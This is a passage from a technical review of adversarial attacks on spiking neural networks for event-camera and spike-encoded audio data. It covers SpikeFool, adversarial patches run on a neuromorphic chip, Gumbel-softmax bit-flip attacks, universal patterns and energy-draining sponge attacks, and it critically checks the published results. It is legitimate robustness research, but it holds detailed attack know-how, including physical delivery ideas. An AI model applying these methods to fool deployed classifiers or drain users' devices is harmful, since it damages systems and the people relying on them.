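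The first two changes make the solver flip whole bits. Each round starts from an array of 0s and 1s. A selected entry stays where it is if it is already at the limit in the direction the solver would move it. Otherwise, it moves by a full unit, or by less if a smaller step reaches the surface. Only the last entry moved can have a fractional value, so rounding affects at most one bit per round.

The solver therefore ranks the possible flips by $(1 - 2x_i)\,w_i$, the first-order estimate of each flip's effect, and uses the linear model to decide how many to make. Continuous-discrete PGD also flips bits in ranked order, but it evaluates the network after every flip, whereas SpikeFool may flip dozens of bits between evaluations.

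Rounding can stall the attack, which is one reason for the minimum step. In the five-bit example with $\lambda = 1$, the solver flips bit 1, which lowers the score to 0.1, and then lowers bit 3 from 1 to 0.8 to cover the rest. (DeepFool's extra 2 percent is too small to matter here.) Rounding returns bit 3 to 1. In the next round the boundary is only 0.086 away, so the solver lowers bit 3 to 0.8 again, rounding undoes it again, and the attack makes no further progress.

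Suppose the minimum, $\eta = 0.3$, applies to the length of DeepFool's step. The step then grows from 0.086 to 0.3 and ends well past the boundary, at a score of −0.25. To reach a surface through that point, the solver has to lower bit 3 to 0.30, which rounds to 0. The score falls to −0.4, and the attack succeeds with two flips, the fewest possible for this input.

Büchel and colleagues introduced η because of a further problem with spiking networks. The network's scores are spike counts, so they change only when an output neuron crosses its threshold one more or one fewer time. Close to the boundary, DeepFool's step is very small and may be too small to change any count. Suppose the correct class leads by 13 spikes to 12, and the step raises the other class's output neuron from a potential of 0.4 to 0.8. The neuron does not reach its threshold of 1, so the count stays at 13 to 12.

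Spike counts can also tie, which almost never happens with the scores of an ordinary network. If two classes have 12 spikes each and the software chooses the correct one, the score difference is 0, so DeepFool's formula gives a step of length zero even though the input is still classified correctly. A minimum step length keeps the attack moving in both cases.

SpikeFool needs the minimum step $\eta$ to work reliably. Without it, the attack succeeded on 12.9 percent of the correctly classified inputs in a sample of 100 N-MNIST recordings (this would be 11 out of 85, since the network's accuracy was about 85 percent). With $\eta = 0.2$, it succeeded on 99.76 percent in a larger test.

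A minimum step length does not help when the gradient is exactly zero, because there is then no direction to step in. Büchel and colleagues say they avoided this problem by using a more effective surrogate function than the one used by Liang and colleagues, who needed random flips to restart their attack.

### Choosing η and λ

The table gives the results for 1,000 recordings from each dataset. Time, queries and flips are medians per recording.

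| Dataset | η | λ | Success rate (%) | Time (s) | Queries | Flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-MNIST | 0.2 | 2 | 99.76 | 30.22 | 45 | 254 |
| N-MNIST | 0.5 | 2 | 99.88 | 13.08 | 26 | 268 |
| DVS Gesture | 0.1 | 3 | 100.00 | 2.78 | 11 | 310 |
| DVS Gesture | 0.1 | 2 | 99.87 | 2.57 | 11 | 200 |
| DVS Gesture | 0.1 | 1 | 97.69 | 3.02 | 17 | 116 |

A larger η makes the attack faster but less precise, because DeepFool's point may lie further beyond the boundary than necessary. On N-MNIST, raising η from 0.2 to 0.5 more than halved the running time and added only 14 flips. Büchel and colleagues still advise keeping η as small as possible without letting the attack stall.

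The sparsity setting λ has a much larger effect on the number of flips. In the five-bit example, $\lambda = 1.5$ gives the two necessary flips in a single round, even without a minimum step. With $\lambda = 2$, the solver's target score is −1.0 and it flips four bits. On the gesture recordings, the first increase of 1 in λ added 84 flips to the median and the second added 110, perhaps because the solver uses the most effective flips first and then needs more of the weaker ones to cover the same distance.

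With $\lambda = 1$, the attack failed on 2.3 percent of the gesture recordings. An attacker could start with this setting and rerun only the failures with $\lambda = 2$. This should bring the success rate close to 100 percent while keeping the median near 116 flips.

Success rate is a poor measure of defences against SpikeFool, because the attack has no limit on the number of flips. Büchel and colleagues tested SpikeFool on networks they had trained to resist continuous-discrete PGD. It still had a high success rate but needed more flips, so the training provided some protection. With a robustness weight of only 0.01, the training also slightly improved accuracy on unaltered recordings.

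### Where the added spikes go

On N-MNIST, with $\eta = 0.5$ and $\lambda = 2$, SpikeFool added an average of 214 spikes per recording and removed 7.6. One likely reason is that an event array contains far more 0s than 1s, so there are many more places to add a spike than to remove one.

These averages come to about 222 flips per recording, which does not fit well with the table's median of 268 for the same settings. Büchel and colleagues report that a minority of attacks needed very large numbers of added spikes, which would normally pull the average above the median. The two figures may come from different runs or sets of recordings.

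Most of the added spikes occur near the beginning of the recording. Büchel and colleagues attribute this to their neurons, which do not leak. Suppose an added spike raises a neuron's potential by 0.3. Without leak, the 0.3 stays until it helps the neuron fire, which could be 50 time bins later. These neurons also use a soft reset, so any surplus above the threshold remains after they fire. A spike added in the last bin can affect only that bin. In a leaky neuron that keeps half of its potential each bin, the 0.3 would fall below 0.01 after five bins, so adding the spike early would be much less useful.

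The training method probably strengthens this effect. Büchel and colleagues trained an ordinary network on N-MNIST recordings summed over all time bins, then copied its weights to the spiking network. The weights therefore contain no information about the order of events, and the attacker loses nothing by putting spikes at the start. The gesture network was trained with backpropagation through time and did learn from the order of events, and its perturbations were less concentrated at the beginning. Büchel and colleagues expect the effect to shrink further or disappear in tasks that depend heavily on timing, such as speech recognition. They suggest that the timing of the added spikes could be used to measure how much a network relies on time.

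The spikes also cluster in space, often as small patches in important parts of the picture. Büchel and colleagues think the networks are naturally robust to isolated spikes at random positions, so concentrated changes work better. On black-and-white MNIST digits, the changes are sometimes meaningful to people too. In one example, the attack closes the upper left part of a 7, which makes it look like a 9. A person might also read it as a 9, so it is questionable to count the network's answer as an error.

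SpikeFool accepts any wrong class, and on gestures the result was most often "other", a category for gestures outside the ten named ones. There were exceptions, such as left-hand waves, which were most often misclassified as clockwise movements of the left hand. On N-MNIST no wrong class dominated.

### The test on a neuromorphic chip

All of these results come from simulations. Büchel and colleagues also tested SpikeFool on the Speck2b, a SynSense chip with 327,000 neurons and a built-in event camera. (Several of the researchers worked for SynSense.) They computed the attacks on a simulated network, converted the altered arrays to lists of events, and sent these to the chip without using its camera.

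The chip has no fixed time steps, and each neuron updates whenever an event arrives. To approximate this, the simulation divided each 200-millisecond gesture recording into 100 bins of 2 milliseconds instead of 20 bins of 10 milliseconds. The attack could not raise any entry above the largest count in the original recording. The settings were $\eta = 0.3$ and $\lambda = 2$.

The conversion to events ignored spike removals because they were rare, so an attack that depended on one could fail on the chip.

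For 777 gesture recordings, they report a success rate of 88.05 percent on the chip, compared with 93.28 percent in simulation.

The two success rates are calculated over different sets of recordings, as the counts in an earlier version of the paper show. Büchel and colleagues started with 1,000 recordings, of which the simulated network classified 833 correctly. The attack fooled it on 777 of these, or 93.28 percent. They then tested only those 777 on the chip. It classified 753 of the originals correctly, and 663 of the altered versions fooled it, which gives the published rate of 88.05 percent (663 divided by 753).

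The chip's figure therefore leaves out the 56 recordings on which the attack had already failed in simulation. If the attack had also failed on the chip for these recordings, and the chip had classified nearly all of the originals correctly, the attack's success rate on the chip would be about 82 percent when calculated the same way as in simulation. The gap between simulation and chip would then be 11 percentage points instead of 5. The 88.05 percent is still a fair measure of how often an attack that succeeds in simulation also works on the chip.

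Büchel and colleagues give several reasons why the chip and the simulation can produce different answers.

- The chip stores each weight with only 8 bits.
- It processes events one after another, which can slightly change their order and affect when neurons in later layers fire.
- When many events arrive together, they wait in a buffer, and the chip may drop some of them.
- The simulated attack does not specify when within a 2-millisecond bin an added event should occur.

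The weights are probably a minor cause, since reducing them to 8 bits in simulation did not lower accuracy on either dataset. Büchel and colleagues think the division of time into bins matters more.

The attacks that succeeded on the chip changed a median of 903 spikes, compared with 200 in the earlier gesture attacks at the same value of λ. Büchel and colleagues say the finer bins make an attack harder to find. The cap of one spike per bin may contribute, because narrower bins discard fewer repeated events and so leave more of the original spikes for the attacker to counteract. But the network and η also differed between the two experiments, so the bins may not explain the whole difference.

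### Patches that work on any gesture

SpikeFool computes its flips offline, so it is unsuitable for attacking a live camera. Büchel and colleagues therefore also tested adversarial patches, which are blocks of events that an attacker prepares in advance and adds to any recording. Each patch is meant to make the network predict a particular target gesture.

To train a patch, they added it to a recording from the training set and used PGD to raise the log-probability the network assigned to the target gesture. They updated the patch until the probability passed a fixed threshold, then moved to the next recording and placed the patch at a new random position. They skipped recordings that already showed the target gesture and went through the training set several times. The same patch had to work across many people, gestures and positions, so an attacker does not need to know in advance which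 recording it will be added to. Training does require access to the network's gradients.

The patches used time bins of 0.5 milliseconds, because patches with coarser timing worked much worse on the chip. Büchel and colleagues placed each patch at a random position within the area of the original gesture. As a baseline, they used random patches of the same size, in which every pixel had a 50 percent chance of producing a spike at each time step. The table shows the percentage of recordings of other gestures that the network classified as the target gesture.

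| Target gesture | Trained patch, simulation | Trained patch, chip | Random patch, simulation | Random patch, chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand clap | 90.3 | 94.0 | 18.8 | 43 |
| Right-hand wave | 99.0 | 89.0 | 80.7 | 76.8 |
| Left-hand wave | 89.8 | 94.1 | 77.0 | 72.2 |
| Right hand clockwise | 87.3 | 81.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Right hand counterclockwise | 79.7 | 65.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Left hand clockwise | 49.7 | 35.9 | 3.6 | 9.0 |
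| Left hand counterclockwise | 51.5 | 43.8 | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| Arm roll | 63.6 | 5.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Air drum | 79.1 | 82.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Air guitar | 92.3 | 87.3 | 12.6 | 0 |
| Other | 64.7 | 66.8 | 16.6 | 17.7 |

In simulation, a trained patch for the right-hand wave succeeded 99.0 percent of the time, but random patches succeeded 80.7 percent of the time. The trained patches for air drum and clockwise right-hand movement are better evidence for the method, since random patches never made the network predict those gestures.

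A patch's position explains part of its effect. Büchel and colleagues found that the network relies heavily on where in the picture a gesture takes place. When they moved a patch far from where its target gesture normally occurs, the network usually predicted the gesture that belonged to the new position. The baseline results with random patches also suggest that position matters. A random patch can produce only one answer per recording, so if the experimenters had used the same patches and positions for every target, the success rates in simulation would add up to little more than 100 percent. The rates add up to 210 percent, so the random patches probably appeared in different places for different targets.

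A network that recognised gestures anywhere in the picture might be harder to fool with a patch. Büchel and colleagues recommend larger networks of this kind where the hardware allows them.

On the chip, the average success rate over all targets fell from 77 to 68 percent. Most of this drop comes from the arm roll, whose success rate fell from 63.6 to 5.0 percent. Without the arm roll, the average fell from 78 to 74 percent. Most of the events in a patch occur at the start of the recording, and the chip could not process them all. Büchel and colleagues think that this loss of events made the arm roll hard to distinguish from a hand clap, which takes place in the same central area. The table supports this explanation, because trained patches for the hand clap succeeded slightly more often on the chip than in simulation, and random patches produced a hand clap 43 percent of the time on the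 chip instead of 18.8.

A patch can easily contain very many events. Over 200 milliseconds, divided into 400 bins of 0.5 milliseconds, a random patch of only 10 × 10 pixels would produce about 20,000 spikes in each polarity it used. By comparison, the 903 spikes changed in the SpikeFool experiment were about 9 percent of a recording, which implies roughly 10,000 original spikes. Büchel and colleagues suggest that limiting the number of events during training could keep a patch within the chip's capacity. This would also make the patch less conspicuous.

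These patches existed only as data. To use one in practice, an attacker would have to make the camera itself produce the events, for example with a small light in its field of view. The light would need precise timing, and the experiment did not test the effect of different viewing distances and angles. *Can invisible physical events easily fool spiking neural networks?* explores this idea using light pulses designed to disturb the timing of an event camera's output without being noticed.

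## Optimising the probability of each flip

The gradient attacks covered so far rank bits using a gradient, which describes the effect of tiny changes, but flipping a bit changes it by a full unit. An attacker can instead treat each bit as random and optimise the probability that it is 1. These probabilities can change by small amounts, and the attacker can still sample an array of 0s and 1s from them.

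This also gives the attacker a more useful slope. As with random rounding, the slope of the expected loss with respect to a bit's probability is the effect of a whole flip, here averaged over the random values of the other bits. Computing it exactly means averaging over every possible array, which is easy for five bits (32 arrays) but impossible for an N-MNIST recording, so the attacker has to estimate it from samples.

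The score function estimator needs only the loss of each sampled array and gives the correct gradient on average. However, its variance grows in proportion to the number of dimensions, as Jang, Gu and Poole (2016) point out in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*. The attacks below instead use their method, which makes the random draw differentiable. Maddison, Mnih and Teh (2016) developed the same method independently in *The Concrete Distribution*.

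### Drawing a bit that has a gradient

The Gumbel-softmax starts from a known method for drawing one of several outcomes. For each outcome, the method draws a number $u$ uniformly between 0 and 1, computes the Gumbel noise $g = -\log(-\log u)$, and adds it to the logarithm of the outcome's probability. It then picks the outcome with the largest total, so each outcome is picked with exactly its own probability.

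For a single bit, this compares $\log p + g_1$ with $\log(1-p) + g_0$. Only the difference $g_1 - g_0$ matters, and it has the same distribution as $\log r - \log(1-r)$, where $r$ is a single number drawn evenly between 0 and 1. The bit is therefore 1 when

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} + \log\frac{r}{1-r} > 0.$$

This is equivalent to $pr > (1-p)(1-r)$, which simplifies to $r > 1 - p$. Since $r$ is evenly distributed, this happens with probability $p$.

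The comparison with 0 is a step function, so the Gumbel-softmax replaces it with the sigmoid $\sigma(v) = 1/(1+e^{-v})$, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1:

$$x = \sigma\left(\frac{\log r - \log(1-r) + \log p - \log(1-p)}{T}\right).$$

The temperature $T$ controls how closely the sigmoid resembles a step. With $p = 0.1$ and $r = 0.95$, the numerator is $2.94 - 2.20 \approx 0.75$. At $T = 1$, $x$ is 0.68, and at $T = 0.01$ it is almost exactly 1. Rounding gives 1 in both cases, because $x$ is above 0.5 whenever $r > 1-p$. Maddison and colleagues prove that rounding gives the correct probabilities at any temperature, including with more than two outcomes.

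### Why a low temperature needs many samples

At a high temperature, the network receives fractions of spikes, which no event camera produces. A low temperature avoids this but causes trouble for the gradient. The derivative of the sampled bit with respect to its probability is

$$\frac{\partial x}{\partial p} = \frac{x(1-x)}{T\,p(1-p)}.$$

In the example, this is 2.4 at $T = 1$. At $T = 0.01$ it is about $4 \times 10^{-30}$, which software using single precision computes as 0.

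Most draws at $T = 0.01$ give the same result. With $p = 0.1$, $x$ lies between 0.01 and 0.99 only if $r$ falls between about 0.896 and 0.904, which happens in 0.8 percent of draws. In those draws the derivative can be as large as 278. The derivative averages close to 1 over all draws, but a single draw is a poor estimate of that average.

Averaging over several draws gives more bits a noticeable gradient at each step. With 10 draws, about 8 percent of bits with $p = 0.1$ receive one. If every bit in an N-MNIST recording had this probability, about 11,000 of the 138,720 bits would receive one at each step. Over many steps, most bits would receive a gradient.

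The low temperature also corrects a bias of the straight-through estimator, which passes the gradient through rounding unchanged. The single-bit loss used earlier, $J_B(x) = 3x^2 - 2x$, has a slope of −2 at 0 even though flipping the bit from 0 to 1 raises the loss by 1. As $r$ moves through its narrow range, $x$ takes every value from 0 to 1, so the average gradient adds up the slopes along the path and gives the correct value, 1. This advantage is weaker in a spiking network because surrogate gradients are not the true slopes of the loss and need not add up to the effect of a flip.

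Jang and colleagues recommend starting at a high temperature and lowering it gradually as a compromise. They also describe a version that rounds $x$ before the network receives it and uses the derivative of the unrounded $x$ in the backward pass. When they trained a generative model of binary MNIST digits with 200 binary hidden units, the ordinary Gumbel-softmax gave a test loss of 105.0, the rounded version 111.5 and the plain straight-through estimator 116.0. These results come from training, where the model can adapt to fractional values, whereas an attacker has to fool an already trained network with inputs that are exactly 0 or 1.

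### Probabilistic PGD

Probabilistic PGD, from Büchel and colleagues, applies the binary formula directly to the input array. At every step it draws 10 arrays at a temperature of 0.01 and averages the gradients of the loss across them. PGD then updates the probabilities instead of the bits. The attack generally performed better than continuous-discrete PGD, but the extra samples made it considerably slower.

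Büchel and colleagues justify treating the bits as random by noting that an event camera is more likely to produce a spike when the change in light is larger. The attack does not depend on this argument, because the recording already exists and the attack uses the probabilities only to search for a better adversarial version of it.

The starting probabilities matter more. They cannot be exactly 0 or 1, because the formula would then contain the logarithm of 0. If every 0 starts with a 0.01 probability of being 1, and every 1 with a 0.99 probability, a draw from an N-MNIST recording flips an average of 1,387 bits before any optimisation. Starting at 0.001 and 0.999 reduces this to 139 flips, but each bit then receives a noticeable gradient only about a tenth as often.

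### Deleting, reversing and borrowing events

In *Exploring Vulnerabilities in Spiking Neural Networks*, Yao, Zhao and Gu use the Gumbel-softmax to attack the raw list of events. They argue that many vision systems bin events internally, so even an attacker who knows the whole network may be unable to feed it a binned array.

Their attack gives each candidate position (a pixel and a time) one of three values: −1 for an event of negative polarity, 0 for no event, or +1 for an event of positive polarity. It can therefore delete an event, reverse its polarity or add a new one. A recording has too many possible positions to consider them all, so the attack considers only the positions of the original events and those of the events in a recording of the target class. The positions taken from the target-class recording all start at 0.

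Each position has three scores, one per value. At every step the attack does the following.

1. It draws 40 sets of values, adding fresh Gumbel noise to the scores and choosing the highest-scoring value at each position.
2. It runs the network on each set and stops if any of them produces the target class.
3. Otherwise, it passes the gradients back to the scores with a straight-through estimator, averages them and updates the scores.

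The loss includes a penalty on the size of the change. The temperature starts high and falls during the attack.

The table shows how often the attack reached the target class. Yao and colleagues selected 100 correctly classified recordings from each dataset and tested two network architectures. The baseline is a one-step fast gradient sign attack that can use the same borrowed positions. The last column shows results for a version of their attack that sends fractional values to the network.

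| Dataset | Network | One-step attack (%) | Whole events (%) | Fractional values (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10-DVS | SEW ResNet-34 | 19.7 | 72.2 | 97.0 |
| CIFAR10-DVS | Spiking ResNet-18 | 16.9 | 64.8 | 88.7 |
| DVS Gesture | SEW ResNet-34 | 15.6 | 86.7 | 100.0 |
| DVS Gesture | Spiking ResNet-18 | 13.3 | 62.2 | 100.0 |
| N-MNIST | SEW ResNet-34 | 11.2 | 53.1 | 100.0 |
| N-MNIST | Spiking ResNet-18 | 13.3 | 78.6 | 100.0 |

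Requiring whole events lowers the success rate by 13 to 47 percentage points, so results with fractional values are weak evidence about attacks on a real event stream. When any wrong class counted as a success, the attack with whole events succeeded on 76 to 99 percent of recordings.

A one-step attack is a weak baseline. Yao and colleagues also ran PGD on ordinary networks, rounding after each step. It succeeded on 78.4 percent of DVS Gesture recordings, compared with 65.6 percent for the Gumbel-softmax attack with whole events. On NCaltech101, an event version of a collection of object photographs, the figures were 63.8 and 59.4 percent. PGD also did better than the whole-event Gumbel-softmax attack on networks trained for robustness. Yao and colleagues emphasise that the fractional version of their attack did better than PGD, but it had the advantage of using invalid inputs.

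On binned arrays, the sampling attack by Liang and colleagues had a slightly higher targeted success rate than the Gumbel-softmax attack in five of six comparisons. The main advantage of the Gumbel-softmax attack is therefore that it can work with raw events.

### How much the borrowed events contribute

The borrowed positions are essential to the attack. The table shows results on CIFAR10-DVS with the SEW ResNet-34 when the attack borrowed only some of the positions in the target recording. The size of the change is the mean squared change per candidate position, where adding or deleting an event counts as 1 and reversing its polarity counts as 4.

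| Share of target positions borrowed (%) | Success rate (%) | Reported change | Change expected from the first random draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.2 | 1.06 | 1.06 |
| 10 | 13.1 | 1.01 | 1.00 |
| 30 | 16.4 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| 50 | 26.2 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| 70 | 51.2 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 100 | 72.2 | 0.76 | 0.74 |

The last column follows from the starting scores, which are 1 for a position's current value and 0 for the other two. A draw keeps the current value with probability $e/(e+2)$, or 58 percent, and picks each of the others with probability 21 percent. An original event therefore contributes $0.21 \times 1 + 0.21 \times 4 = 1.06$ on average, and an empty borrowed position contributes 0.42. This assumes that both recordings have the same number of events.

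The reported values are almost identical to these, so the successful examples on CIFAR10-DVS differ from the originals about as much as random draws made before any optimisation do. Such a draw keeps 79 percent of the original events in place (some with reversed polarity) and adds events at 42 percent of the target recording's positions. The network may be responding to a thinned copy of the target recording. A control experiment could test this by making the same random draws without computing gradients. On the other two datasets, the reported changes without borrowed positions were larger than 1.06, so the optimisation probably had more influence there.

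Other results support the view that the target recording matters. On CIFAR10-DVS with the SEW ResNet-34, the success rate was only 21 to 25 percent when the extra positions came from recordings of other classes, and 21 to 26 percent when they were random. The exception was N-MNIST with the Spiking ResNet-18, where random positions reached 66 to 70 percent, compared with 78.6 percent for positions from the target class.

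These perturbations are large. Yao and colleagues count about 195,000 changed positions for CIFAR10-DVS recordings, which contain about 202,000 events on average. For N-MNIST, they count about 3,800 changes for 3,900 events. They call the perturbations subtle and report that the attack adds or removes events equal to 15 to 19 percent of the adversarial recording, but that figure seems to be the net change in the number of events, so an addition cancels out a deletion.

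Increasing the penalty lowered the success rate in most experiments but left the number of added or removed events about the same. This may be because many successful examples come from early draws, before the penalty has had much effect on the scores.

The number of samples per step mattered more. Increasing it from 10 to 40 raised the attack's success rate against SEW ResNet-34 from 49 to 72 percent on CIFAR10-DVS and from 27 to 53 percent on N-MNIST. Yao and colleagues attribute this to less noisy gradients. However, the attack stops as soon as any sample succeeds, so 40 samples also give it four times as many chances per step. Averaging gradients over 40 samples but testing only 10 of them for success could separate the two effects.

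Temperature had a large effect on some networks and almost none on others. On CIFAR10-DVS with the SEW ResNet-34, a falling temperature with a setting of 2 gave 72 percent, compared with 54 percent at 1 and 44 percent at 5. On DVS Gesture with the Spiking ResNet-18, all the settings gave 62 percent.

### A probability for each flip

Raptis and Stratigopoulos (2025), in *Input-Specific and Universal Adversarial Attack Generation for Spiking Neural Networks*, optimise the probability that a bit flips, instead of the probability that it is 1. Their attack keeps a real number for every bit, starting from random values, and uses the Gumbel-softmax to turn it into a flip value $q_i$ between 0 and 1. It then moves each bit towards its opposite:

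$$\tilde{x}_i = x_i + (1 - 2x_i)\,\beta\, q_i.$$

The scaling factor $\beta$ starts at 1. A threshold of 0.5 turns $\tilde{x}_i$ back into a 0 or 1, so a bit flips when $q_i$ is above 0.5. A straight-through estimator passes the gradient through the threshold. When $\beta = 1$, the gradient with respect to $q_i$ is $(1-2x_i)\,g_i$, where $g_i$ is the gradient at bit $i$. SpikeFool ranks bits by this same first-order estimate of a flip's effect, but this attack updates all the flip values together and recomputes the gradient after every update.

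The attack minimises a weighted sum of three losses.

- The similarity loss keeps the perturbation small. It is the variance of an array that contains a 1 for every flipped bit and a 0 for every other bit, minus an allowance that grows when progress stalls.
- The winning-class loss is the number of output spikes for the class that the network originally predicted.
- The margin loss is $\max(0,\ n_{\text{old}} - n_{\text{new}} + d)$, where $n_{\text{old}}$ and $n_{\text{new}}$ are the spike counts of the original and new classes and $d$ is the desired lead. If the counts are 20 and 24 and $d = 5$, the loss is 1, so the attack tries to extend the lead by another spike.

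If a share $s$ of the bits flip, the variance is $s(1-s)$, which is almost equal to $s$ when flips are rare. Raptis and Stratigopoulos chose the variance over a direct count of flips because the optimisation converged faster. In principle, this choice could mislead the attack, since the variance also falls to 0 when every bit flips.

The attack runs for a fixed number of iterations and returns the array with the lowest total loss, which may not be the successful array with the fewest flips. The winning-class loss keeps falling as the attack removes output spikes, even after the prediction has changed, so the result depends on the weights of the three losses. A final search that tries to undo each flip could reduce the number of flips further.

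Raptis and Stratigopoulos tested the attack on N-MNIST, DVS Gesture and the Spiking Heidelberg Digits (SHD), a set of spoken English and German digits. A model of the inner ear converts each SHD recording into spikes on 700 frequency channels. All three experiments used time bins of 1 millisecond, and the attack succeeded on every recording that the networks had classified correctly.

| Dataset | Recordings | Bits per recording | Bits flipped (%) | Mean time (s) | Longest time (s) | Mean iterations |
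|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-MNIST | 69,369 | 693,600 | 0.0305 | 2.28 | 6.31 | 114 |
| DVS Gesture | 1,304 | 47,513,600 | 0.0018 | 2.47 | 4.68 | 74 |
| SHD | 9,921 | 700,000 | 0.0585 | 9.77 | 36.42 | 1,008 |

These perturbations are small, but the percentages make them look even smaller because the arrays are so large. On N-MNIST, 0.0305 percent is about 210 flips if the percentage covers all the bits.

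The number of bits does not determine how long the attack takes. On average, the attack took fewer iterations on gesture recordings than on N-MNIST recordings, although gesture recordings have 69 times as many bits. It took almost nine times as many iterations on SHD recordings as on N-MNIST recordings, which are about the same size. Raptis and Stratigopoulos say they did not encounter the severe vanishing gradients that Liang and colleagues reported. They trained their networks and computed the gradients with SLAYER, a different training method, so the difference may come from the networks or the surrogate rather than the Gumbel-softmax.

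### One pattern for every recording

The same paper describes a universal attack, which adds one fixed pattern of spikes to every recording. To build the pattern, Raptis and Stratigopoulos run the network on the whole dataset once and add up the gradients of the classification loss for all recordings. The total is large where most of the gradients share a sign, because gradients of opposite sign cancel out. A Gumbel-softmax turns the totals into values between 0 and 1, and rounding these gives the pattern. A second pass through the dataset measures how often the pattern works.

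The published formula seems incomplete. With the binary Gumbel-softmax, a total gradient of 0 gives a probability of 50 percent, so about half of the bits with no gradient would become spikes. But the published patterns contain spikes at fewer than 1 percent of positions, so the code must scale the values differently or include an offset that makes spikes rare by default.

The pattern changed the network's answer on 87.7 percent of gesture recordings and 78.4 percent of SHD recordings. The attacker can prepare it in advance, but it was 10 to 44 times as large as the average perturbation made for a single recording, depending on the dataset.

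Raptis and Stratigopoulos conclude that their universal pattern is better than the adversarial patches of Büchel and colleagues because its success rate on DVS Gesture is 87.7 percent, compared with an average of 77 percent for the patches. But a patch succeeds only if the network predicts its target gesture, while the universal pattern succeeds with any wrong answer, which is easier to achieve.

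The table of results by gesture confirms this. The universal pattern scores 100 percent for five gestures, and all 11 scores add up to 964 percent. These must be the rates at which the pattern fools the network on recordings of each original gesture, because a single pattern can produce only one answer per recording and so could not reach these rates for 11 different targets. The patch figures in the same columns refer to target gestures.

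Under the easier definition, the best patch would do at least as well. The patch for the right-hand wave succeeded on 99 percent of recordings of other gestures in simulation. If the 11 gestures are equally common, it succeeds on at least 90 percent of all recordings, even if it never works on a right-hand wave. But a patch probably adds many more spikes, so a fair test would limit both methods to the same number.

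### Flips that raise energy use

An attacker may also want to drain a device's battery without changing its outputs. Security researchers call this a sponge attack. It suits spiking networks because a neuromorphic chip uses energy mainly when spikes travel. Each time a spike reaches a connection, the chip performs one synaptic operation, which uses about 23.6 picojoules on Intel's first Loihi chip.

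In *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs*, Raptis and Stratigopoulos (2026) adapt their flip-probability method to this goal. They keep the Gumbel-softmax, the threshold of 0.5 and the straight-through estimator, but change the losses. One loss pushes every neuron to fire in every time bin. Another, the inverse of the spike count for the originally predicted class, helps keep the prediction unchanged. The variance of the perturbation again discourages flips, but the attack has no fixed limit on their number.

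The first of these losses treats all spikes equally, but the energy a spike uses depends on how many connections it reaches, so the loss does not quite match the goal. On N-MNIST, the attack multiplied the number of spikes by 1.87 but the number of synaptic operations by only 1.50. Weighting each spike by its number of connections would target energy use directly.

Raptis and Stratigopoulos also describe a universal version, which flips the same bits in every recording. They average the gradient of the energy loss over 10 training recordings per class, scale the result, and add a negative offset so that most bits have a low flip probability. They then draw the flip pattern once with the Gumbel-softmax. The table compares the two versions on the full test sets.

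| Dataset | Version | Flips | Increase in synaptic operations | Answers unchanged (%) | Extra energy per recording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-MNIST | Per recording | 5,494 | 1.50× | 99.5 | 1.66 mJ |
| N-MNIST | Universal | 2,936 | 1.19× | 91 | 0.64 mJ |
| SHD | Per recording | 2,167 | 1.61× | 99.9 | 0.034 mJ |
| SHD | Universal | 304 | 1.24× | 73 | 0.014 mJ |
| DVS Gesture | Per recording | 54,569 | 2.60× | 98.5 | 13.24 mJ |
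| DVS Gesture | Universal | 30,465 | 1.09× | 89 | 0.81 mJ |

The version that optimises each recording separately is effective but slow. On an Nvidia A100 GPU, it took an average of 4.6 seconds to find its best result on N-MNIST, 1.1 seconds on SHD and about four minutes on DVS Gesture. Raptis and Stratigopoulos therefore treat it as an upper bound on what such attacks can achieve, and the universal version as the practical threat.

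The universal version is much less stealthy, and a user might notice the network's errors before the battery drain. The attack changed more than a quarter of the predictions on SHD and lowered accuracy by 6 to 10 percentage points across the three datasets. On N-MNIST it also delayed the network's decision by about 42 of the 300 time bins.

Much of the N-MNIST pattern may be random. The offset is −6, which gives a bit with no gradient a 0.25 percent chance of flipping. Over 693,600 bits, chance would produce about 1,700 flips, more than half of the 2,936 in the pattern. On DVS Gesture, where the offset is −13, chance would produce only about 107 of the 30,465 flips. Comparing each pattern with the same number of random flips would show how much the gradient contributes.

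The total drain is also modest. At one gesture per second, the universal pattern would use an extra 70 joules a day, or about 7 watt-hours a year, roughly half the capacity of a typical phone battery. These figures are estimated from counts of synaptic operations and leave out the energy the chip uses to update its neurons and stay switched on, so a real device's total consumption would increase by a smaller percentage than the table shows.

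Raptis and Stratigopoulos suggest that an attacker could create the pattern with compromised camera software or a fixed light in the camera's view. The software attack is plausible, since a program can flip any bit. The light would have to flicker, because a steady one produces no events. Even a flickering light could not reliably remove the events that the pattern is supposed to delete, and its flicker would have to be synchronised with the start of each recording.

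## Adding flips in groups and removing the unneeded ones

Testing every bit of event data on the network takes too many queries, while the gradient attacks on event arrays flip bits without testing each one first. The sparse dynamic attack, from Lun and colleagues' *Towards Effective and Sparse Adversarial Attack on Spiking Neural Networks*, combines the two approaches. It uses the gradient to shortlist bits, tests each one on the network, and flips all the useful ones together. Once the network misclassifies the input, the attack removes unneeded flips.

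### Choosing and testing the flips

The attack lowers a Carlini–Wagner-type loss $L$, usually the output of the correct class minus the highest output of any other class. Each round has four steps.

1. The attack computes the gradient $g$ of the loss at the current array. Flipping bit $i$ changes it by $1 - 2x_i$, so the attack keeps only bits for which $(1 - 2x_i)\,g_i \le 0$, meaning that the flip should not raise the loss. It also sets aside the bits it has already flipped.
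2. Of the remaining bits, it selects the $k$ with the largest gradients. In the first round $k$ is 10, in the second 20, and so on.
3. It flips each selected bit on its own and measures the change in loss, $\Delta L_i = L(x \text{ with bit } i \text{ flipped}) - L(x)$.
4. It flips all the bits for which $\Delta L_i \le 0$ together and records their individual effects.

The attack then checks the network's answer. If it is still correct, another round begins, up to a limit of 500.

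Step 3 measures a finite difference, the counterpart of a derivative for a change of a full unit. This catches errors in predictions based on the gradient. For example, the single-bit loss $3x^2 - 2x$, used earlier to show the bias of the straight-through estimator, has a slope of −2 at 0, which suggests that flipping the bit would lower the loss. But the flip raises the loss from 0 to 1, so the test rejects it.

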